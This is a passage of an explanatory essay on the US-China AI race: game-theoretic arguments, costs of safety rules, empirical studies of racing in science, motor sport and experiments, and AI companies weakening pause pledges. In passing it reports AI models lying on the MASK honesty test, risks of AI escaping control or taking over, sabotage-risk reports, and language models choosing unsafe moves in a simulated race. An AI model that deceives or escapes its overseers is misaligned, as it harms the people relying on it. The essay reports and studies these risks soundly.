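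A long lead may also invite an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that if China can steal American research, it will keep up, and if it cannot, it may use force before the United States gains a decisive advantage. China would have less reason to attack if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety work. Aschenbrenner accepts that each side will have a strong incentive to disable the other's computing clusters.

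Another difficulty is that the race may have no finishing line. In a patent race, nothing a loser does after the discovery affects the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI could remain dangerous long after the first AGI, since later systems may escape control and people may misuse a system that had been safe for years. Dominance may also depend on staying far ahead rather than on reaching a particular level first.

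If the United States spends 18 months of a two-year lead on making one generation of AI safe, it starts on the next generation only six months ahead and has to race again to rebuild its lead. Aschenbrenner expects the leader to avoid this by using its power to impose rules on everyone else. His plan to spend the lead on safety therefore requires the dominance that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt any country can achieve.

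### Does a close race make a truce easier?

Aschenbrenner favors negotiating from a clear lead. He calls hopes for an earlier safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could break it in secret and a few months' advantage might be permanent. The opposite argument is that a close race gives both sides the best reason to stop, since neither can be confident of winning.

Suppose a safe victory is worth 100 to a state, a defeat or a disaster is worth 0, and a truce is worth 50 to each side. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of finishing first and the winner has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, racing is worth 63 to the leader and 7 to the follower, so the leader will refuse a truce. In an even, equally dangerous race, racing is worth 35 to each side, so both would prefer a truce. If the closer contest also raises the chance of disaster to 60 per cent, racing is worth only 20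 to each.

Both arguments are sound but incomplete, because a close race makes a truce more valuable and also makes cheating more tempting. Fiercer competition had a similarly mixed effect on the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

The outcome then depends on whether each side can detect cheating in time. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful because they think a superintelligence project would use so much energy and equipment that outsiders could hardly miss it, and would look quite different from civilian uses of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states would need strong penalties even for small violations. They also expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power a project requires, so inspectors who look for large data centres may eventually miss a project. In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI.

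### Money and urgency for safety

A government can want safer AI purely out of self-interest. The Action Plan explains that developers often can't say why a model gave a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It therefore recommends a programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, to make AI easier to understand, control and protect from attack. It also supports better testing and government checks of frontier models for risks to national security.

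Racing could also help safety research by producing the systems researchers need. Findings about weak models may not apply to strong ones, and more capable AI can do some of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as one of the best arguments for racing, because it means slowing AI development would also slow safety work.

They reply that racing shortens the time available at every level of capability. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI and use it for safety work before the next one replaces it.

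More money can partly make up for lost time. If the time between AI generations halves and research output grows in proportion to the number of researchers, doubling their number keeps safety work per generation constant. If output grows only with the square root of their number, the field needs four times as many. Rivalry therefore improves safety only if it increases the output of safety research by a larger factor than the speed of development. The DARPA programme would increase the safety level, but that alone does not show whether rivalry meets this condition.

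Money is least useful for work that depends on public debate or negotiation. Democracies need time to pass laws, and rival states need time to reach agreements. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes both harder. Even technical tests lose much of their value in a race, because a warning that a system is unsafe helps only if the developer can stop without falling too far behind.

States also want a particular kind of safety, AI that obeys its owner. Of the five catastrophic risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, this would address only a takeover by AI with goals of its own. An obedient system could still help its owner seize power, or frighten a rival into a preventive war. Rapid change could still overwhelm institutions, and people could still hand over more and more decisions to AI until they had no real control.

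### What safety rules would cost the United States

Opponents of AI regulation often say that safety rules would hand the race to China. Scott Alexander estimated in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) that the rules then under discussion would cost the United States 1 to 2 per cent.

Alexander put the American advantage in computing power at ten to one, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. He then considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These mainly required the largest developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could cause mass casualties and report dangerous results to the government.

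Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit organisations that did similar tests, had yearly budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for testing at a large company. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most about a thousandth to the training cost. People at AI labs told him that delay, staff and complexity would make the true cost of testing about ten times as high, or 1 per cent of the training cost. He added another 1 per cent for the demands he expected next, which were outside audits and devices that report where chips are.

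A 2 per cent increase in cost reduces an advantage of 10 to 1 to about 9.8 to 1. If equal percentage gains in computing power always save the same amount of time, this is a delay of three to six days. Even if the true increase were 20 per cent, the advantage would be 8.3 to 1 and the delay one to two months.

Chip exports matter far more. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Allowing direct sales of advanced chips could reduce the US lead to about twice as much.

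Safety rules might help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect their models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. American caution could also strengthen the officials in China who want more safety there. And modest rules now might prevent a catastrophe that would frighten the government into imposing much harsher ones.

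Alexander also doubts that China is competing mainly on the quality of its models. Drawing mostly on personal conversations, he describes a Chinese strategy called "fast follow". China would accept being one to two years behind in AI models while it caught up in chip production, and would try to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. If he is right, rules that discourage schools and businesses from using AI could set the United States back more than safety tests at a few large developers would.

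His estimate is rough. The tenfold adjustment came from informal conversations, and treating delay as a training cost could hide the effect of a rule that held up a release for months. The estimate also excludes a pause, which Alexander notes most advocates want only if China joins.

Still, the estimate poses a problem for both sides. Anyone who wants a two-year lead in order to spend six months of it on safety has little reason to object to rules that cause a six-day delay. But such a short delay also gives researchers almost no extra time, so the rules can reduce the danger only if the tests find problems and developers and governments act on them.

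### Two powers or one?

The case for a balance of power starts from distrust of any country that faces no opposition, including one's own. In Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), Cowen calls unopposed power the biggest risk of all. He cites the Vietnam War as an example of American wrongdoing and warns that "we might become worse to the extent we can act without constraint". He wants American voters to revive the anti-war scepticism of the 1960s and 1970s, but does not conclude that China should be stronger. People who prefer two powers go further, because they doubt that a government with overwhelming force would listen to its own sceptics.

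Katzke and Futerman share that doubt. They argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country and could carry out a coup far more easily. Aschenbrenner hopes the American constitution would prevent this. Katzke and Futerman reply that democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people, and that a secret, hurried project would make those people even less accountable.

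According to Katzke and Futerman, Chinese strategists also value a balance in which each side remains vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. This gives China a reason to oppose American dominance, but it is not an argument for racing. Anyone who wants two powers to restrain each other should hope that neither wins or builds a decisive lead.

The balance may also be less stable than the nuclear one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that AI will make it easier to find submarines and missiles, so each side will worry about losing its weapons in a surprise attack. AI could also leave leaders less time to recognise a false alarm.

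Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose preserving the balance through mutually assured AI malfunction, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks if possible and missiles if necessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time. But if cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a state might fire at a data centre it wrongly believed to house a dangerous project. Cheaper and more dispersed training would also weaken the threat over time.

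### Cheaper and better AI

Andreessen expects AI to follow the path of cars, electricity and mobile phones, which were expensive at first and then spread to almost everyone. He believes the makers of such technologies are "highly motivated to drive down their prices" because they want the largest possible market (Fortune, 2023).

Lower prices require competition between companies, but not rivalry between states. Companies within one country can cut prices to win each other's customers, and companies in different countries can do the same without their governments competing for military dominance. National rivalry may raise prices if governments restrict chip sales or stop companies from sharing research.

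Rivalry between states gives governments a reason to encourage open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The White House wants American open models to become global standards and says they have "geostrategic value". In 2026, a16z, the venture capital firm Andreessen founded with Ben Horowitz, complained that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technology was running in "every major US company and university lab". That is surely an exaggeration, but it shows how Chinese competition can strengthen the case for free American models.

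Sharing capability benefits users, and in Gan's model it can also weaken the motive to hurry. But a country that gives away its best AI models also gives away much of its lead, and Aschenbrenner fears what North Korea or terrorists could do with them. The United States therefore cannot use the same models both to give everyone cheap access and to keep a long lead. The Action Plan leaves developers to decide which models to release.

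## Whether racing lowers quality: evidence from science, sport and experiments

Both supporters and critics of an AI race with China rely on assumptions about how people work when they are afraid of losing. Race models cannot test those assumptions, because the modeller decides in advance whether haste lowers quality. Testing them requires a contest in which researchers can measure the quality of the work separately from its speed and importance.

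### The race to publish protein structures

Scientists compete to publish first because the first team to report a discovery gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) examined this competition in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Drug designers use these shapes to find molecules that will attach to a protein and change what it does.

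To work out a protein's structure, a scientist usually grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and builds a model of the molecule that fits the resulting pattern. With more time, the scientist may get a better crystal by adjusting the temperature and acidity, and a closer fit by refining the model.

Journals require scientists to deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores them all in the same way. Hill and Stein combined three of its measures. The first, resolution, is the finest detail visible in the X-ray data. The second measures how well the model fits roughly a tenth of the data, which the scientist sets aside while building it. The third counts the unrealistic bends in the modelled protein. The archive calculates or checks the scores, so scientists cannot inflate them. The scores also reflect only how well the scientist did the work,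 whereas citation counts would depend on the topic's importance and the author's fame.

Hill and Stein expected racing to lower quality most in the most important projects. Under the stopping rule for research projects, a bigger reward makes a scientist hurry only because it attracts rivals. To test this, they needed to measure how important each project looked before anyone began it. They used what scientists already knew about each protein, such as its type, its species, its gene and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how highly its structure would rank in citations over its first three years. They called this prediction the project's potential. It explains about 18 per cent of the variation in citation rank, but it only has to capture what a scientist could have guessed in advance.

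The main results cover 16,215 structures from university and company laboratories, each the first of its kind. Hill and Stein counted a project as part of a race if a second team had already deposited a near-identical structure by the time the first team's became public. The table compares projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

| | Low-potential projects | High-potential projects |
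|---|---|---|
| Chance of being in a race | About 6% | About 4 percentage points (over 60%) higher |
| Time from X-ray data to finished structure | About 1.8 years | About two and a half months shorter |
| Quality | | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

If quality follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.7 standard deviations takes a structure from the median to below about three-quarters of the others. Yet papers on the highest-potential structures had more authors, about 7.5 on average compared with 6.5 for the lowest. Competition can therefore attract more effort to a problem while lowering the quality of what each team produces.

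Some of the lost quality matters in practice. By one rule of thumb, drug design needs a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or finer (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and about 35 per cent of these structures fall short of that. Drug developers have also targeted sharply resolved structures more often, although this may be because they paid for better structures of the proteins that interested them.

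### Rushed, or just difficult?

Allowing for protein size, in case important proteins are harder to solve, reduced the gap in quality by only a tenth, although larger proteins do get lower scores. The gap also appeared within the work of individual lead scientists, whose high-potential structures were about 0.5 standard deviations worse than their low-potential ones, so careless scientists choosing important projects cannot explain most of it.

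A better comparison is with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aimed to map as many kinds of protein as possible and cared less about being first. They published papers on 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories. If important proteins were just harder to map, quality should have fallen equally steeply in both kinds of laboratory as a protein's potential rose. But from the 10th to the 90th percentile of potential, it fell by about 0.26 standard deviations in the genomics groups and 0.65 in the others. On obscure proteins, where races were rare, both did equally good work.

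From the difference between the two declines, Hill and Stein's preferred estimate is that competition lowers quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. The same comparison suggests that competition shortens the work by more than four months. Hill and Stein think the true effect on quality is probably larger, because the genomics groups may have raced a little too.

The effect of racing could also be smaller. A rough structure may be worth publishing only if the protein is important. University laboratories would then publish worse structures of important proteins than of obscure ones even if they had no rivals, while genomics groups, which rarely write papers, would not. Comparing structures within the same journal does not solve this, because an editor may accept a rougher structure if the protein is important.

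A survey experiment avoids the problem by assigning rivals at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others read that this was very unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 per cent lower on a list of six. The drop was 5 to 10 per cent for the most demanding checks, which were repeating the main experiments and running additional ones.

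Asked separately, scientists who expected to publish in a leading journal put the chance of having a rival at 72 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for those who expected a middling one. Hill and Stein then extended the survey to other fields, from ecology to optics, and received 8,237 replies. Competition shortened planned work in every field and reduced planned checks in nearly all.

Fewer than one in ten researchers invited to the wider survey completed it, and people may be reluctant to admit they would skip a check. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that rivalry affects speed much more than care. Structural biologists planned to cut their time by about a third but their checks by only a few per cent. They may have intended to work longer hours or put other projects aside, which is the extra effort that tournament theory predicts. But scientists can also do every check less thoroughly,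 which the survey would not detect.

### When later work can repair the damage

Racing's damage to the quality of protein structures was mostly temporary. When Hill and Stein looked at the best version of each structure deposited since, about 75 per cent of the lost quality had returned. On average, the first improvement took 3.1 years to appear and the best version took 4.1.

Improving a rushed structure took a lot of work because it usually meant starting again with a new crystal. Hill and Stein describe a scientist who could spend a year on a structure with a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or rush out a 3.0 version in six months. If the scientist rushes, somebody else needs a full year to reach 2.5, so the field spends 18 months on work that could have taken 12.

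Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such repeats since 1971, assuming a cost of about $120,000 per structure. Other plausible costs per structure widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. Hill and Stein attribute all the repeats they count to racing and don't subtract the benefit of having a rough structure sooner, so the net loss could be lower. They also leave out the harm from delaying drug research until a better structure arrived.

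Structural biologists once had a custom that prevented some of this waste. When a scientist announced a successful protein crystal, others usually left that protein alone. Until then, rivals are useful because nobody knows who will manage to grow a crystal, and each team adds a chance of success. Once a crystal exists, the work is more predictable, and a second team mainly forces the first to hurry. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

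The recovery depended on conditions that may not hold for a dangerous technology. The archive scored every structure, so other scientists could see which ones were poor. A poor structure did little direct harm before scientists replaced it, and they could still study the protein.

Suppose rushing a project benefits society by $50,000 but adds a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If the work can be redone for $120,000, the expected cost of the flaw is $12,000 and rushing is worthwhile. If the flaw instead causes $10 million of permanent damage, the expected cost is $1 million, 20 times the benefit. A researcher who pays for neither the repair nor the damage has the same reason to rush in both cases. Evidence that a field usually corrects its mistakes is therefore no reason for confidence about mistakes that can't be corrected.

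Some failures fall between these extremes. In 2020, AstraZeneca gave some volunteers in its COVID-19 vaccine trial half doses by mistake, which Hill and Stein think was probably due to extreme time pressure. Even though regulators could require a large trial, a hurried company could still make mistakes in running it. Correcting this one would have meant enrolling new volunteers and starting again.

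### Prizes and crashes in motor racing

A crash is harder to undo than a poor protein structure, and racing drivers have strong personal reasons to avoid crashing. Organisers record both finishing positions and accidents, so researchers can use motor racing to test whether a stronger incentive to win reduces safety.

Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, tested the theory that the gap between prizes determines how hard contestants try. They followed drivers in two American racing series, NASCAR (stock cars) and the International Motor Sports Association (sports cars). Larger prize gaps improved drivers' performance but made their driving less safe, and both effects peaked at the higher gaps. For a given gap in dollars, how organisers distributed the prize money had little influence on individual performance.

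The result fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a stronger wish to win can partly overcome the fear of a disaster. But organisers do not set prizes at random. The richest races may also have faster tracks and stronger drivers, which could cause more accidents whatever the prize. Becker and Huselid's NASCAR data also came from a single season, which limits how much the prizes could vary.

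Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament*, studied how close the competition was rather than the prize. NASCAR drivers collect points over a season, so they can see how many rivals are near enough to take their place in the standings. Drivers crashed more often when more rivals were just below them in the standings. This threat affected crashes more than the chance to overtake the drivers just above them.

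In race models, too, close rivals try harder and take fewer precautions. But drivers with similar points are often about equally fast, so they may spend more time near each other on the track and could collide more often without taking extra risks. A crash is also a rougher measure of care than a protein score, since a careful driver can be hit by a reckless one.

Neither study shows how rivalry affected the safety of the sport as a whole, which also depends on rules that drivers do not make. NASCAR made head and neck restraints compulsory in October 2001, eight months after the champion Dale Earnhardt died in a crash. Competition can make each driver less careful while an organiser with the power to set rules raises safety for all of them.

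### A laboratory race for evidence

Laboratory experiments can remove the doubts about difficulty, prizes and tracks, because the experimenter decides who competes. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) asked participants to work out which of two colours was more common in a grid of hidden tiles. Participants could uncover tiles one at a time and guess whenever they felt ready. Some raced a rival to be the first to answer correctly, while others did not. Competition led participants to guess after seeing fewer tiles, and their guesses were less accurate.

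A calculation shows why this kind of haste is tempting. Suppose 60 per cent of the tiles in a very large grid are blue. A player who uncovers 15 tiles and picks the more common colour will be right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for a player who uncovers only five. Cutting the work by two-thirds lowers accuracy by only 11 percentage points, which may be worthwhile for somebody who fears losing the whole prize. But anybody who relies on the answer then faces a 32 per cent chance of error instead of 21 per cent, an increase of half.

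Scientists face a similar choice when they decide how many people or animals to include in a study. Larger samples take longer, so Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) predicted in a theoretical model that competition would lead to smaller samples and less reliable results. The tile game supports the first step in that argument, that rivalry itself changes how much evidence people collect. It cannot show how large the effect is in a real laboratory, where scientists have long-term reputations to protect and reviewers can demand more data.

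### People in a simulated AI race

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In all, 340 people completed the experiment.

In every round, each player chooses Safe, which moves their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves it one and a half. Unsafe also earns more points in that round. Two Safe players earn 1 point each and two Unsafe players earn 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earns 2.4 and leaves the other with 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. When it ends, whoever is ahead wins 100 points, or the players share them if they are level.

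The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback is a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. Tied players face the same risk, but a player who loses the race does not.

The table shows a player's expected points under these rules in a race of nine rounds, the average length the rules imply.

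| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player chooses Unsafe once, rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Player always chooses Unsafe, rival never does | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player never chooses Unsafe, rival always does | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player can win the whole prize with one Unsafe choice at little risk, even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. But if both players keep trying to get ahead when the maximum is 60 or 90 per cent, both end up much worse off than if neither had tried.

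Fernández Domingos and Han recorded their main predictions before collecting the data, and these failed. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but from the second round onwards both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. They also expected each participant's willingness to gamble, which they measured beforehand, to affect the choices, but it had no clear effect. In a group they added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the Unsafe rate was 64 per cent.

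This weak response to danger is evidence against the idea that rivals will slow down by themselves when the risk is higher. But the risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, and the possible loss was small. The race prize was £2, and nobody could earn a bonus of more than £5 in the whole experiment.

The finding in the title came from a later search for other patterns. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for a player one step behind than for one who was level. In the model that included the player's first choice of the game, a pattern this strong would arise by chance just under 5 per cent of the time. Without that first choice, the figure was 11 per cent. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were instead more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. These data therefore don't support a claim as strong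 as "Falling behind drives unsafe development".

The rival's last move was a better predictor. When a player had chosen Safe in a round, the odds of switching to Unsafe in the next were about 80 per cent higher if the rival had chosen Unsafe. A 50 per cent chance of switching, for example, would become about 65 per cent. However, some pairs may have been more reckless from the start, which would make the two players' choices look connected. In Fernández Domingos and Han's preplanned analysis, which allows for such differences, the increase was about a third and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

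The rules give a player who has given up on winning a reason to choose Unsafe, because it pays more in every round and the loser of the race never suffers a setback. A company that falls behind in AI does not have this protection, because its system can still cause an accident.

Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have chosen Safe more often without one. The tile game is better evidence on that question because some of its participants did not compete. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, players can also be safer only by going slower. They cannot invest in making safe development faster, so the results cannot show whether rivalry would increase safety research.

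### Language models in the same race

A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same game. They ran 30 two-player races with each model and compared its choices in the first five rounds with those of the human participants.

| | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
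| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The payoffs were the same for every player, so they cannot explain why one model chose Unsafe nearly five times as often as another. Individual models also played more uniformly than people did. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into 11 common patterns of play, people's games fell into every pattern, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three mostly safe ones.

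Pham and colleagues added a sentence to some models' prompts that described their company's executive as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-tolerant raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer's instructions may therefore matter more than the competitive situation when such a model makes decisions in a race.

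Falling behind affected the models differently. In races with three to five players and no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. With a description that encouraged risk, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50 per cent) than when leading (63 per cent). GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost identically in every position.

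Pham and colleagues warn that the reversal may not mean that leading causes a model to take more risks. Unsafe choices move a player forward faster, so the players in front are often those who were already taking more risks. The same problem affects the human data, in which winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. An experimenter would have to assign leads at random to separate the effect of leading from the risk-taking that produced the lead.

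Adding competitors had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. These comparisons cannot settle whether more rivals increase danger, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompts.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues examined a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about updating the state of the race after a move and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. Giving it the correct arithmetic for each choice during play raised its Unsafe rate from 52 to 61 per cent, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. If the other models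 make similar errors, some of their Unsafe choices may result from those errors and have little to do with rivalry.

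## What AI companies have done under competition

AI companies have billions of dollars at stake, rather than the few pounds in a simulated race, and their mistakes can harm other people. Most of the leading companies have published rules for handling dangerous systems, which outsiders can compare with what the companies later did. In 2025 and 2026 the companies added safeguards and disclosed more of their failures, but several also weakened their promises to stop if safety fell behind.

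### Weaker promises to pause

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the company's 2023 promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists some precautions that Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do. It also recommends stricter precautions for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following those alone.

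Anthropic's reason for changing its policy could come from a race model. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this "has not yet arisen", so it changed the policy based on how it expected competitors to behave.

The old promise always had exceptions, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how they grew. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version also let it do so if any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third version left existing safeguards unchanged but changed the starting point for future ones. Anthropic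 used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix to the 2026 policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead |
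| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the speed of 2018 to 2024, into one.

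In Fudenberg and colleagues' patent race model, too, a leader slows down once its rival is far behind, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back when their rivals do. But Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, the most dangerous case in most race models. The second promise also becomes less likely to apply as the field grows, because it depends on every competitor having strong measures. If each of four competitors had an independent 80 per cent chance of having them, the chance that all four did would be only 41 per cent.

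In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That leaves room for good judgement, but it does little to help competitors predict what Anthropic will do, which they need to know if they are to slow down together.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may lower its safeguard requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

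These conditions would slow a race to the bottom, but a careless competitor could still determine how far OpenAI lowers its safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 on a scale of 100 and a competitor releases a similar system with safeguards that rate 30. OpenAI could drop to 31 and still have stronger safeguards than the competitor. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the competitor's system becomes more dangerous, because OpenAI's system then adds relatively less risk.

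### Rules that gave way to releases

A company can also fail to keep a safety promise without rewriting it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes cases from 2025 and 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, collected.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the clearest case. In August 2025 it adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

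In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said that under OpenAI's own safety framework, this rating required the company to show that it had safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule covered only models that could also work by themselves for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The framework lists the requirement in a table as a possible response to long-range autonomy, which supports OpenAI's reading, but the wording of the requirement makes high capability in an area such as cybersecurity the trigger, which supports the critics.

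Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model the same month. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google had promised new evaluations whenever a model improved materially, but it told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied. It later said it had also run further safety tests. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model.

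A group that looks for violations will find some, and Gallagher does not count the releases that followed the rules. Still, the cases fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, because anyone can see when a company releases a model and how it scores on a reasoning test, but few people can tell whether its safety tests were adequate.

Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could force a commercially devastating slowdown. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

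On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet do all the work of a junior AI researcher, but acknowledged that this ability was becoming harder to rule out. A model with that ability would have crossed a threshold that required the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later, the company's new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so in this case the public lost less information than the rule change suggests.

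The law adds little deterrence. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was roughly $20 billion a year, or more than $1 million every half hour. Anthropic also wrote a separate, less detailed framework to satisfy the law, so its scaling policy remained voluntary.

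### Low grades, mostly falling

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asks outside experts to grade AI companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The last column of the table covers existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

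| | Overall, late 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, four received a lower one and only Meta received a higher one. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a danger threshold came near. Some cited what competitors might do.

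The grades reflect the reviewers' views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several reviewers share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, which may partly explain their low marks. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them.

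Reviewers judged each company against what they thought adequate, so the grades come closer to measuring the safety gap than the safety level. A company could do more safety work than before and still get a lower grade if its systems had become more dangerous. The finding about pledges is more reliable because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

The three companies with the best safety grades also make the strongest public AI models. This fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take more precautions than its followers. The pattern could also arise because richer companies have more money for testing.

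### More safeguards and more disclosure

The safety level has almost certainly risen. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first in 2023. Anthropic (2026) says its policy pushed it to develop classifiers, which are programs that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says some other companies now use similar ones. Anthropic hoped for this kind of imitation when it spoke of a race to the top.

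Laws, as well as rivalry, have led companies to publish these frameworks. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish them, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to show how the company's practices match the Californian and European rules. The laws drew on the voluntary frameworks, so imitation between companies may have led to rules that apply whether or not companies imitate each other. In 2026, however, the Future of Life Institute was still urging four of the nine companies it assessed (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) to publish a full framework.

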